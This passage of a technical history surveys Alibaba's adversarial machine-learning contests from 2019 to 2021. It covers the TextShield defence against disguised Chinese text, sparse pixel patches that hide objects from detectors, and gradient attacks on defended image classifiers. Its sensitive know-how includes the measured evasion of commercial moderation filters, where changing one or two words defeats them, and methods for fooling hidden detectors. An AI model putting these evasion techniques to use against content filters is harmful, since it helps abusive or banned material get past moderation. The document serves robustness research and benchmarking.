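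Their defence, TextShield, works in front of the classifier and inside it. First, a translation network of the kind used between languages turns disguised Chinese into plain Chinese. Li and colleagues trained it on two million pairs of disguised and original sentences for each task. Second, the system describes every character in three ways: by its meaning, learned from the characters that usually appear near it; by its shape, which a small image network extracts from a picture of the character; and by its sound, taken from its pinyin. A look-alike has the wrong meaning but nearly the right shape, and a homophone has exactly the right sound. The classifier then combines the three descriptions. For an altered text $x_{adv}$ with the correct label $y$, the aim is

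$$F\left(E\left(\arg\max_{x^*} \; p(x^* \mid x_{adv}; \theta)\right)\right) = y$$

where $p$ is the probability that the translator, with weights $\theta$, gives to a corrected text $x^*$, $E$ produces the three descriptions, and $F$ is the classifier. The translator only has to undo enough of the disguise for the classifier to get the label right, so some altered characters can remain.

The table compares an ordinary convolutional text classifier with the same classifier protected by one version of TextShield.

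| Test | Abuse, undefended | Abuse, TextShield | Pornography, undefended | Pornography, TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary test posts | 88% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy on real disguised posts with more than three changes | 45.8% | 90.4% | 39.8% | 91.5% |
| Success rate of attacks built on the undefended classifier | 100% | 8.8% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Success rate of attacks built on the classifier under test | 86.0% | 21.9% | 83.9% | 23.6% |

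The figures of 100% arise because the test used only texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier. The last row reports a harder test, in which the attacker queried the whole system, including the translator, and adapted to its answers. Attackers in the Google and IJCAI contests could not do this. Attackers succeeded more than twice as often when they could adapt, so testing only transfer attacks would have made TextShield look much safer than it was.

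The adaptive test still favoured TextShield in one respect, because Li and colleagues generated the translator's training pairs with the same six tricks that the attack used. The results on real posts are better evidence, since people wrote those disguises themselves. On these posts, the translator restored more than 60% of inserted characters, but less than 20% of the homophones in abusive posts and less than 30% of those in pornographic ones. It also struggled with altered pinyin. The researchers did not test attacks that use the system's internals, which they left for future work.

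Later attackers combined the same features of the script. In 计算机应用 (*Journal of Computer Applications*), Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) described an attack that takes its substitutes from a dictionary, a network that compares the shapes of characters, and a language model that fills in blanks. It chooses which word to change first by combining the classifier's confidence with how widely the language model's guesses for that position vary.

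### Hiding objects with 5,000 pixels

The fourth round was the Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection, one of two contests attached to CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management (Dimitrov and Zhu, 2021, *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020*). The AnalytiCup workshop took place online on 22 October 2020. *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020) describes the winning entry and gives the number of teams as 1,701, compared with 1,175 places on the text round's leaderboard.

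An object detector draws a box around every object it finds in a picture and gives each box a confidence score. It then discards boxes that score below a threshold. If an attacker pushes every box's score below the threshold, the detector reports an empty scene, although a person still sees the people and cars in it.

The organisers supplied about 1,000 photographs, each 500 by 500 pixels, from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A team could change at most 2% of the pixels in each photograph, or 5,000 pixels, and the changed pixels could form at most 10 connected patches. The organisers did not limit how much a pixel could change, so turning one from black to white counted the same as altering it slightly. Teams in the contests described earlier had mostly spread faint changes over a whole picture, but here they had to make strong changes in a few places.

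For a photograph $x$, its altered version $x^*$ and a detector $m$, the score was

$$S(x, x^*, m) = \left(2 - \frac{\sum_k R_k}{5000}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\min\left(F(x;m),\, F(x^*;m)\right)}{F(x;m)}\right)$$

Here $R_k$ is the number of pixels in the $k$-th patch and $F$ is the number of boxes the detector reports. The second bracket is the share of boxes that disappear, and the first is larger when the patches use fewer pixels. If a detector finds 10 objects in a photograph, a team that hides all of them with the full 5,000 pixels scores (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. A team that hides only eight but uses 1,000 pixels scores higher, at (2 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 1.44.

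The formula also counted boxes regardless of what they contained. An attack that hid a person but made the detector report a nonexistent kite gained nothing, because the total stayed the same. That attack would have succeeded completely for someone trying to get one banned object past a filter.

A team's final score was the sum over all photographs and four detectors, with a maximum of about 8,000. Teams had access to the internals of YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The other two detectors were hidden, so attacks had to transfer to them.

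### Lines, crosses and grids

Liu and colleagues won with a score of 3,761, slightly less than half the maximum. Their program computed gradients through both known detectors, picked the pixels with the strongest effect and changed them in the direction that raised the loss. It then repeated the process on the altered picture, up to about ten times. The team had noticed that some objects respond to an attack early and others much later, so a program that chose all its pixels at the start would use them up on the early ones.

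Scattered pixels would have broken the limit of 10 patches, because each isolated pixel counts as a patch. The program therefore joined neighbouring key pixels with straight lines, which use the fewest pixels to connect two points. For photographs where the attack on the known detectors already needed few pixels, it kept ten key pixels and drew only short lines between them. For the hardest photographs, it used 35 key pixels and longer lines.

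The team reported that attacks built on only one of the two known detectors scored about 2,500 or 2,600. Using both raised the score to about 3,560, and the adjustment for each photograph added another 200. Adding the second detector therefore raised the score about five times as much as the adjustment did. In the winning targeted attack of 2019, adding a third model had likewise helped more than clever weighting.

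Bao, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, describes the fourth-placed entry, from Tsinghua. Bao put a thin cross on the centre of each detected object, on the theory that detectors rely heavily on an object's centre, and used the gradients to choose the colours of the cross. The separate scores show how hard transfer was:

| Target | Bao's score | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
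| YOLOv4, known | 1,610 | 2,000 | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN, known | 1,174 | 2,000 | 59% |
| Two hidden detectors together | 356 | 4,000 | 9% |

Faster R-CNN resisted better partly because it proposes more than 100,000 candidate boxes per picture, over ten times as many as YOLOv4, and an attacker has to suppress them all. Bao used no special technique to improve transfer, so a team could probably have done better against the hidden detectors. Still, an entry good enough for fourth place did little against detectors that Bao could not inspect.

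Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020), in *Object Hider*, from Beihang University in Beijing, finished in the top seven and concentrated on where to put the patches. They compared two methods:

- The heatmap method uses the detectors' gradients to map which regions of the picture matter most to the boxes, and puts patches on the hottest ones.
- The consensus method first attacks each detector separately with a change that may fall anywhere, keeps the strongest patches from each attack, and lets the detectors vote on the final locations. The team added a third detector, EfficientDet, to the vote.

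Both methods then changed the pixels inside the chosen patches step by step until the boxes disappeared. The team also thinned the patches into grids, which cover a larger area with the same number of pixels, and tried several patch sizes for each picture.

| Version | Heatmap | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Basic patches | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| With grids | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| With grids and several sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

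The paper's score covers only the two known detectors, so these totals probably can't be compared with the winner's. In the table, the two placement methods differed by 117 to 464 points, while grids and sizes together added more than 1,300 points to either one. This seems at odds with the team's claim that patch location is crucial, although both methods were sensible and the team reports no test with random locations.

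Other entries also suggest that shape matters. *DPAttack* (2020), which came second, used patches shaped like grids and asteroids, again to spread a few pixels over a wide area. Zhang, Wang and Ruan, in *Fooling Object Detectors*, finished 17th with 2,415 points. Their program chose pixels by their effect on the detector and then dropped any pixel with too few chosen neighbours, which produced compact blobs. After reading the leading teams' solutions, they concluded that lines work better than blocks and use fewer pixels, and that location matters less. They conjectured, but had not yet tested, that this is because a detector's early layers process the picture through small windows, and a line passes through many more of these windows than a block of the same area.

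The limits on the area and number of patches resemble those of a physical attack, in which an attacker prints a compact patch and sticks it on an object in front of a camera, but the scoring rule led entries away from such attacks. Bao acknowledged that square and round patches are more practical in the real world, but chose crosses because they used fewer pixels. A camera would probably blur a line one pixel wide, and no team reported testing its patches on paper.

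### Forged images

The fifth round probably concerned forged images, but its task, date, partners and result remain unconfirmed. It most likely ran in late 2020, after the detection workshop in October and before registration for the sixth round opened on 15 January 2021. Forgery differs from adversarial examples because a forger who changes the amount on a receipt wants to fool people as well as software. A shopping company could well receive such images in refund claims, but the round's rules are still unknown, so it is unclear how closely the task resembled checking those claims.

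### From the contests to Alibaba's filters

The text round was the closest to work that Alibaba's moderation systems were already doing. Alibaba's GreenNet service detected abusive and pornographic text. Li and colleagues attacked GreenNet and services from three other Chinese companies, using the same method and limits as in their other tests.

| Service | Accuracy on ordinary posts (abuse) | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per success |
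|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% | 86.8% | 1.34 | 40.1 |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% | 93.8% | 1.36 | 33.4 |
| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% | 88.8% | 1.34 | 35.3 |
| Netease Yidun | 80.5% | 90.3% | 1.38 | 42.1 |

All four companies had claimed to handle look-alikes and homophones, yet changing one or two words usually defeated their services, which were about as vulnerable as the undefended classifiers the researchers had built. The accuracy figures are less fair to the companies, because the researchers trained their classifiers on posts from the same collection, while each service applied its company's own definition of abuse. This matters less for the attack figures, since even a strict filter is of little use if a writer can get past it by changing a word.

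The detection round was less like real moderation. Teams tried to hide every object from the detectors, while a seller of banned goods needs to hide only one and still show it to buyers. The seller also has no reason to stop at changing 2% of the pixels. However, a human reviewer would notice strong noise in a product picture, and Zhao and colleagues admit that the noise in their pictures is obvious. The hidden detectors were the most realistic part of the task because a seller cannot inspect Alibaba's models, though a seller can learn from repeated uploads.

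No published account of the 2020 rounds says that a result changed a filter Alibaba had in service. The TextShield paper of August 2020 comes closest, saying that Li and colleagues were integrating their defence with GreenNet, but it is unconfirmed whether they finished. They noted that TextShield adds parameters to the classifier, which could slow the system or raise its cost, and they planned to compress the models.

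In any case, the integration would not show that the contests improved the filter. TextShield came out of a research partnership between Alibaba and Zhejiang University. Its paper does not present it as a contest entry, and none of the three organisers of Alibaba's 2019 contest co-wrote the paper.

Alibaba's rules for the sixth round required winners to hand over their models and code, and offered the top 20 teams a fast track into Alibaba Security's campus recruitment. The company could therefore test a winning attack against its own filters or hire the people who wrote it. It is unconfirmed whether the 2020 rounds had the same terms, and there is no public record of Alibaba running such a test.

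## 2021: attacks on defended image classifiers

In Alibaba's earlier image contests, much of the difficulty came from models that the teams could not inspect. In one track of the sixth round, in early 2021, the teams' programs received the gradients of every model they attacked, and all the models were defended. Alibaba Security and Tsinghua's TSAIL group ran this track alongside a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The round's other track set no limit on how much teams could change an image.

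The organisers wanted better tests of defences. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) explained that stronger attacks had soon defeated most published defences, so it was hard to tell which ideas worked. Researchers who propose a defence usually report its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after an attack. A weak attack, or a strong one with badly chosen settings, raises this figure and makes a poor defence look good.

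Croce and Hein measured how large the errors were in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They attacked 49 defended models from papers at recent leading conferences, all in the same way. All but one had a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One of the eight, from Pang and his co-authors at Tsinghua, fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%.

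### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack became the standard test. It corrects two faults in ordinary PGD, the step-by-step attack most researchers had relied on.

The first fault is the fixed step size. The loss stops rising after a few steps, at a level that depends on the step size chosen. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of its steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if it kept the step size at the last check and has found no better image since.

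The second fault is in the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, $p_i$ is the resulting probability, and $y$ is the correct label. Suppose a model has only two labels and the correct one leads by 10 points. Then the wrong label's probability, which multiplies the whole gradient, is about 0.00005. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so it can still work with a number that small. Now multiply all the model's scores by 20. Its answers stay the same, but the lead is 200 points and the wrong label's probability is about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the image never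 changes. Large scores can therefore make a model look robust when the attack has merely stalled. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 model with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images, but the whole of AutoAttack cut it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $m$ is the highest score of any wrong label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 20 multiplies the numerator and denominator by 20 as well, so the ratio and its gradient stay the same.

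AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the ratio, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the useful ones. It uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks use the same settings for every model, so researchers testing a new defence don't need to tune them and can't do it badly.

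Combining the attacks matters because any one of them can fail completely. Against one defence, FAB fooled the model on no additional images, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%.

Counting the worst result for each image also avoids the weakness of the 2017 contest, where averaging over many attacks made TSAIL's winning denoiser look more robust than it was. White-box tests also measure the worst case. Someone with the model's internals can run any attack available to an outsider, so a model that withstood every white-box attack within a budget would withstand every black-box attack within that budget. But worst-case accuracy can understate how well a filter works in practice. A seller trying to get a picture past a shopping site's filter doesn't have the model's gradients, so a filter with poor worst-case accuracy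 may still stop most sellers.

### The contest's rules

Teams submitted source code written for ARES, TSAIL's software platform for testing robustness. The contest had three stages:

| Stage | Models | Images per model | Who advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 known models: 13 for CIFAR-10, 2 for ImageNet | 1,000 | Top 100 teams |
| Second | 15 secret models, with the same split | The same 1,000 | Top 20 teams |
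| Final | The same secret models | 10,000 | |

In the later stages, teams had to write general attacks because their programs ran against secret models. While running, a program could use only a model's raw scores and the gradients computed from them, so teams could not build an attack around a particular network's inner layers.

The budget was 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, and the organisers trimmed any larger change. The score was the average share of images that the models got wrong:

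$$\mathrm{Score}(A) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{M_i \in M} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_j, y_j) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left(M_i(A(x_j)) \neq y_j\right)$$

Here $A$ is the attack, $M$ is the set of models, $D$ is the set of labelled images, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The formula also counts images that the model would have got wrong without an attack. For example, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues that labelled 87.14% of images correctly before AutoAttack and 44.04% after it. An equally good contest entry would have scored 55.96 on that model, including 12.86 points for images the model already got wrong. Every team got these points, so they did not affect the ranking.

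A program could average at most 100 backward passes per image, which compute gradients, and 200 forward passes, which compute scores. Each backward pass also counted as a forward pass. A run had to finish within three hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor. By comparison, AutoAttack used about 1,170 backward and 4,720 forward passes per image when the winning team later ran it on a typical CIFAR-10 model.

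All the models were adversarially trained. The organisers said they chose these defences because they were the best available, gave the same output for the same input, and always had gradients. With a defence that adds random noise, an attack's score would vary from run to run. Restricting the contest to adversarially trained models made it fairer but narrower, since it excluded defences such as TSAIL's own denoiser and the frequency filter from the 2019 contest.

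### The field and the results

More than 1,600 teams took part and sent in over 2,500 entries, of which the organisers judged about 100 to be of high quality. That is only about one and a half entries per team, so many teams probably registered and never submitted anything. The top six were very close:

| Team | Institution | First stage | Second stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | 52.53 | 50.93 | 51.104 |
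| UM-SIAT | University of Macau and Chinese Academy of Sciences | 52.39 | 50.65 | 50.961 |
| S3L | ShanghaiTech University | 52.13 | 50.56 | 50.955 |
| BorderLine | Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 52.40 | 50.69 | 50.895 |
| Kanra | Indiana University and University of Wisconsin–Madison | 52.18 | 50.65 | 50.888 |
| BalaBala2020 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | 51.89 | 50.55 | 50.887 |

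The final tested 15 models on 10,000 images each, or 150,000 image-model pairs. The winners fooled the models on about 325 more pairs than the sixth-placed team.

### Better places to start

Much of what the leading teams had in common came from one earlier paper, *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020), by Tashiro, Song and Ermon. PGD can get stuck, so researchers run it several times on each image, starting each time from a different random change within the budget. Tashiro, Song and Ermon noticed that these starts were less varied than they looked, because a model usually gives nearly the same scores to copies of an image with different random noise.

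Their remedy, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), looks for starts that the model scores differently. The program draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each label and takes a few steps that push the scores in that direction:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of raw scores, $w$ is the list of random numbers, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the image within the budget. If $w$ has 0.7 for "cat" and −0.4 for "truck", the steps tend to raise the cat score and lower the truck score. Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting image, and each restart uses a new $w$.

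On a defended CIFAR-10 model, two such steps raised the average distance between the scores of different starts from 0.38 to 6.41. Tashiro and colleagues then ran PGD from both kinds of start with equal amounts of computing. The model's accuracy fell to 46.06% from random starts and 44.45% from diversified ones. With more steps, the new method lowered it to 44.00%, slightly below what the best earlier attack had reached with 60 times as many steps.

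BorderLine, the fourth-placed team, recorded its first-stage score each time it improved its program, so its results show how much the diversified starts were worth in the contest:

| Version of the attack | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 | |
| With output-diversified starts | 51.76 | 5.58 |
| With a different target label at each restart | 52.09 | 0.33 |
| With momentum | 52.23 | 0.14 |
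| With the team's own starts in place of ODI | 52.40 | 0.17 |

The published starting method accounted for 5.58 of the 6.22 points gained. Targeting a different label at each restart and adding momentum were also known techniques. The team's own idea was to push the starting image's scores towards those of another real photograph, reasoning that random numbers may not resemble the scores of any real picture. This added 0.17 points, or about 25 more wrong answers among the first stage's 15,000 pairs. The team reported no repeated runs, so some of that gain may be luck.

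The gain from ODI is much larger than the 1.6 points that Tashiro and colleagues found, partly because the contest included models on which plain PGD performs badly. In the winning team's later tests on two first-stage models, diversified starts lowered accuracy from 54.63% to 42.91% on one that used feature scattering, but only from 54.02% to 53.31% on the TRADES model. BorderLine also did not describe its plain PGD in detail, and a poor set-up would have inflated the gain.

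In the first stage, PGD with diversified starts scored only 0.13 points less than the team that eventually finished sixth. The top teams therefore competed mostly on how they allocated the 100 backward passes.

### Where the leading teams spent their passes

The limit on passes was an average over all images, so a program that fooled one image in five passes could use the other 95 on a harder one. S3L, the third-placed team, tried PGD on the contest's models and found that, for each model, about half of the images were easy to attack, about 40% were almost impossible, and the remaining 10% had adversarial examples that took many steps to find. That 10% decided the contest, and a program that settled the other 90% in five passes each would have about 950 passes for each remaining image.

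S3L tried to do this with what it called an outside-inside attack. The program first attacks each image with twice the permitted budget, for example 16 levels instead of 8, in five steps. It then shrinks the change to the permitted size, and if the image still fools the model, the program stops working on it. If the attack fails even with the double budget, the program drops the image, because an image with no adversarial example within 16 levels has none within 8. A five-step attack can miss an adversarial example, and the team acknowledged that it had no guarantee. It put the rate of wrongly dropped images at about one in 10,000.

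The winners also gave up on some images, but made the decision gradually. They built on PGD with diversified starts and described a fuller version of their method in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). At each restart the program does three things:

1. It ranks the remaining images by their loss and drops those with the lowest. In the published version the share dropped grows by 10 percentage points at each restart, up to 90%, and then more slowly to 97%.
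2. It finds a new start for each image, using directions that have worked on this model.
3. It runs PGD, usually for more steps than at the previous restart, and shrinks the step size as it goes.

The step size follows a cosine curve:

$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\left(\frac{i \bmod T}{T}\,\pi\right)\right) + \eta_{\min}$$

where $i$ is the current step and $T$ is the number of steps in the restart. With a largest step of 8 levels, the program moves 8 levels at the beginning, about 4 halfway through and about 1.2 after three-quarters of the steps. The contest entry used 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps. Even at 10 steps each, 17 restarts would need 170 backward passes per image, so the program could afford them only because it had stopped working on most images by then.

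The second item in the list was the winners' main improvement on ODI. Liu and colleagues attacked 11 defended models from random directions and found that the successful directions were unevenly spread, in a pattern that differed from model to model. Lowering the correct label's score first helped on some models, as expected, but raising it first helped on others, which the team suspected had masked gradients. The program therefore uses random directions in the first restart, records which signs were most common among the successes, and favours those signs afterwards. On a second, partly different set of 11 models, the favoured directions lowered accuracy more than purely random ones did, by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points on seven models and 0.39 to 2.51 points on the other four. Reversing the favoured directions gave worse results than random ones on all 11.

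UM-SIAT, in second place, concentrated on the loss. It had noticed that cross-entropy often gave gradients too small to be useful, the fault that Croce and Hein had described, and it divided every score by the correct label's lead:

$$L_{\text{sur}}(z, y) = L\left(\frac{z}{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i},\; y\right)$$

After the division, the correct label leads by exactly 1, whether it led by 10 points or 200 before. Its probability is then at most $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%, so the wrong labels' probabilities, which scale the gradient, add up to at least about 27%.

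UM-SIAT's program also adapted its attack to each model. It first ran a short general attack, then attacks aimed at the three most likely wrong labels. If the targeted attacks sharply lowered the model's accuracy, the program treated the model as weak and divided its remaining passes among nine target labels. Otherwise it used them all for the general attack.

BalaBala2020, which placed sixth, used a technique that required no backward passes. It added together the changes that had worked on other images and tried the sum on each remaining image, since a change that fools a model on one image sometimes works on another.

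### How close the attacks come to the truth

The scores suggest that gradient attacks on these models had nearly reached their limit. The six best entries used different losses, starting points and schedules, yet finished within 0.22 points of one another. Liu and colleagues tested their published method on nearly 50 models, and it lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on every one, but only by about 0.1 points on average. Their method saves computing because it needed about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes, although the published version used about twice as many passes as the contest allowed.

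For badly defended models, the choice of attack still makes an enormous difference. The table gives two of the CIFAR-10 models that Liu and colleagues tested:

| Test | TRADES | A regularisation defence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reported by the model's developers | 56.43% | 77.68% |
| PGD | 54.02% | 52.77% |
| PGD with diversified starts | 53.31% | 19.73% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | 1.35% |
| The winners' method | 53.01% | 0.89% |

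The successive attacks barely change the figure for TRADES but defeat the other defence. A large difference between the results of a simple attack and a strong one therefore suggests that the model's gradients are masked.

Agreement between attacks does not prove that a model is robust, because an attack that finds no adversarial example may have missed one. The contest entries could also have missed the same examples, since at least four of the top six used ODI and BorderLine modelled its own starting points on it. UM-SIAT's account does not mention ODI, which makes its similar score slightly better evidence.

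Croce and Hein give only one firm check of AutoAttack's results, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The developers of one defended model had proved that it would label at least 93.32% of the altered test digits correctly, whatever the attack. It labelled 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so its accuracy under the strongest possible attack must be between those two figures. No one had a comparable proof for the contest's models, and Croce and Hein noted that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when attackers could make large changes to the images.

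Even if the contest's results were close to the limit, the models still performed poorly. They labelled only about 49% of the images correctly after the winning attack, although most of the images were tiny photographs in ten classes and few people would notice a change of 8 levels.

Another objection concerns the kind of attack these tests represent. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), simple detectors for altered CIFAR-10 images missed at most 7% of those made by AutoAttack, but between 41% and 55% of those made by DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two older methods that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. AutoAttack's strength in fooling classifiers evidently makes its images easier to spot, so a system with a detector might be safer than its robust accuracy implies. But an attacker who knew about the detector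 would also try to fool it, and attackers defeated earlier clean-up defences this way.

### The ARES benchmark after the contest

TSAIL had built ARES for an earlier study of the same problem, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), in which Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 models with 15 attacks. An appendix to the conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), explains that existing software supported fewer than ten of the 15. They found that adversarially trained models were the most robust, and that one defence could be more robust than another at one perturbation budget but less robust at a different one. They therefore recommended plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets. The 2021 contest used a single budget for each dataset. This mattered less for ranking attacks than it would have for ranking defences, but a program that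 won at 8 levels might not have won at 4.

After the contest, the organisers opened a public benchmark on ARES. It tested models with the contest's five best attacks and several standard ones, and anyone could upload a new attack or defence. A larger version appeared in 2023, with Yuan He, Hui Xue and Yuefeng Chen of Alibaba among its creators. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used it to test 55 ImageNet models against attacks and on ordinary difficulties such as blur, bad weather and unusual viewpoints. The 2023 version used FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack as its white-box attacks and no longer included the contest's winning attacks.

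The 2023 study does show why a range of budgets is useful. Two earlier groups had disagreed about whether Transformers, a newer type of network, resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Liu, Dong and their co-authors traced the disagreement to the different budgets the groups had used. They also found that adversarial training cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from 75.9% to 66.1% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, and from 34.1% to 30.2% on average across ten test sets without attacks. For a shopping site's filter, that loss could outweigh the protection.

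TSAIL later released *ARES 2.0*, which also covers object detectors, but development seems to have stopped. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)*, a short project page dated June 2026, mentions neither ARES nor the contest.

The rival benchmark *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) has lasted better. Its public ranking uses AutoAttack and now covers more than 120 models. Like the Alibaba contest, it restricts the kinds of model it accepts. Its maintainers also accept results from stronger attacks or attacks tailored to a particular defence, according to a copy of their documentation on Ecosyste.ms. This is sensible, because developers can end up designing defences that beat a fixed test without being robust.

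CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a benchmark-tracking page with entries dated 2026, still treats RobustBench as the standard, with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. The page lists only three results, so it is weak evidence of what most researchers do, but it suggests that the usual test had changed little since before the contest and that faster attacks like the winners' had not replaced AutoAttack.

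## 2021: attacks without a limit on the change to the image

Alibaba Security and Tsinghua ran one track of Alibaba's sixth round on ImageNet photographs, which teams could alter however they liked as long as people could still tell what the photographs showed. The white-box track, held at the same time, limited every attack to a change of 4 or 8 levels per pixel. A seller trying to get a picture past a shopping site's filter has no such limit.

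In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) explained why the organisers set no limit on the change to the image. They argued that real attackers do not have to keep their changes small, and that large, visible changes are the greater threat to models in use. They gave no example of such an attack on a real service.

### Why a real attacker need not hide

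*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had made the argument in much more detail. It sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind. Goodfellow, who had helped run Google's 2017 contest, was a co-author.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could notice | None found |
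| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to evade a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks ordinary | A banned visitor wears a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Any input that carries a certain content | A spammer writes an advertisement, or a criminal writes malware |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

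Most research on defences claimed to address the empty case. The pirate has no reason to hide the cropping, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with a worse picture. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar point about stop signs, a common example in papers on self-driving cars. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is reliable and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

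They also objected that a pixel budget is a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will notice if a whole photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but many pixels along the edges of objects change a great deal. A different change of the same measured size can ruin the picture.

Small budgets let laboratories compare their tests of the same model, because any laboratory can check that no pixel has changed by more than 8 levels. Proving that a model resists attack also requires an exact definition of the changes allowed. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), by the team that won the unrestricted track, accepts that pixel distances match human perception poorly, but still measures changes by the size of the budget because nobody has an exact measure of perception.

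Later researchers found 18 published defences weaker than their developers had reported. Gilmer and colleagues could cite this as evidence that comparable numbers had not been reliable, but the researchers could catch the errors only because the rules were fixed and anyone could rerun the tests. A claim to resist all changes that keep an image's content would be much harder to refute.

### Fifteen thousand photographs and hidden models

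The organisers took 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, choosing only ones that the target models labelled correctly, and divided them into three sets of 5,000.

| Stage | Target models | Who or what scored the images |
|---|---|---|
| First | EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101, Inception v4 | A program |
| Second, lasting seven days | EfficientNet-L2, ViT-Large, ResNeSt-269 | A program |
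| Final | Not named | People |

Teams altered the photographs on their own computers and uploaded them up to five times a day. They had no access to the models, so every entry was a transfer attack. Hourly leaderboard scores let them adjust an attack to the first three models by trial and error. The organisers later replaced all three with larger models, which put teams that had relied on this at a disadvantage. As a modest defence, the models also padded and blurred each image before classifying it. Unlike the organisers of the white-box track, Chen and colleagues mention no adversarial training for these models.

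In *Attack_classification_models_with_transferability*, yufengzhe1 (2021), a member of the fourth-placed team, Advers, explains that the team did not know what size of image the target models took. The contest's photographs measured 500 by 500 pixels, but most ImageNet networks take images of 224 or 299 pixels a side, and shrinking an altered photograph weakens the attack. The team tried making its changes at all three sizes, and 224 worked best and needed the least computing.

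The ten teams with the highest scores in the second stage reached the final. Experts chose ten more from the teams just below, without knowing whose entries they were judging. Chen and colleagues say once that the experts chose from places 11 to 30 and once that they chose from places 11 to 50. Finalists submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on the last 5,000 photographs, which no team had seen.

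### The automatic score

In the first two stages, a program multiplied an entry's success rate by two measures of image quality:

$$S = 100 \times S_{\mathrm{ASR}} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},\,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,(\mathrm{LPIPS}_c - 0.2)}$$

$S_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the attack success rate, from 0 to 1. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the set of altered images with the set of originals, using features from a trained network. Researchers mostly use it to judge whether computer-generated pictures look natural. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares each altered image with its original, using features from the layers of another network. Identical images get 0 on both. The subscript $c$ means that the program raised LPIPS values below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowered those above 0.7 to 0.7.

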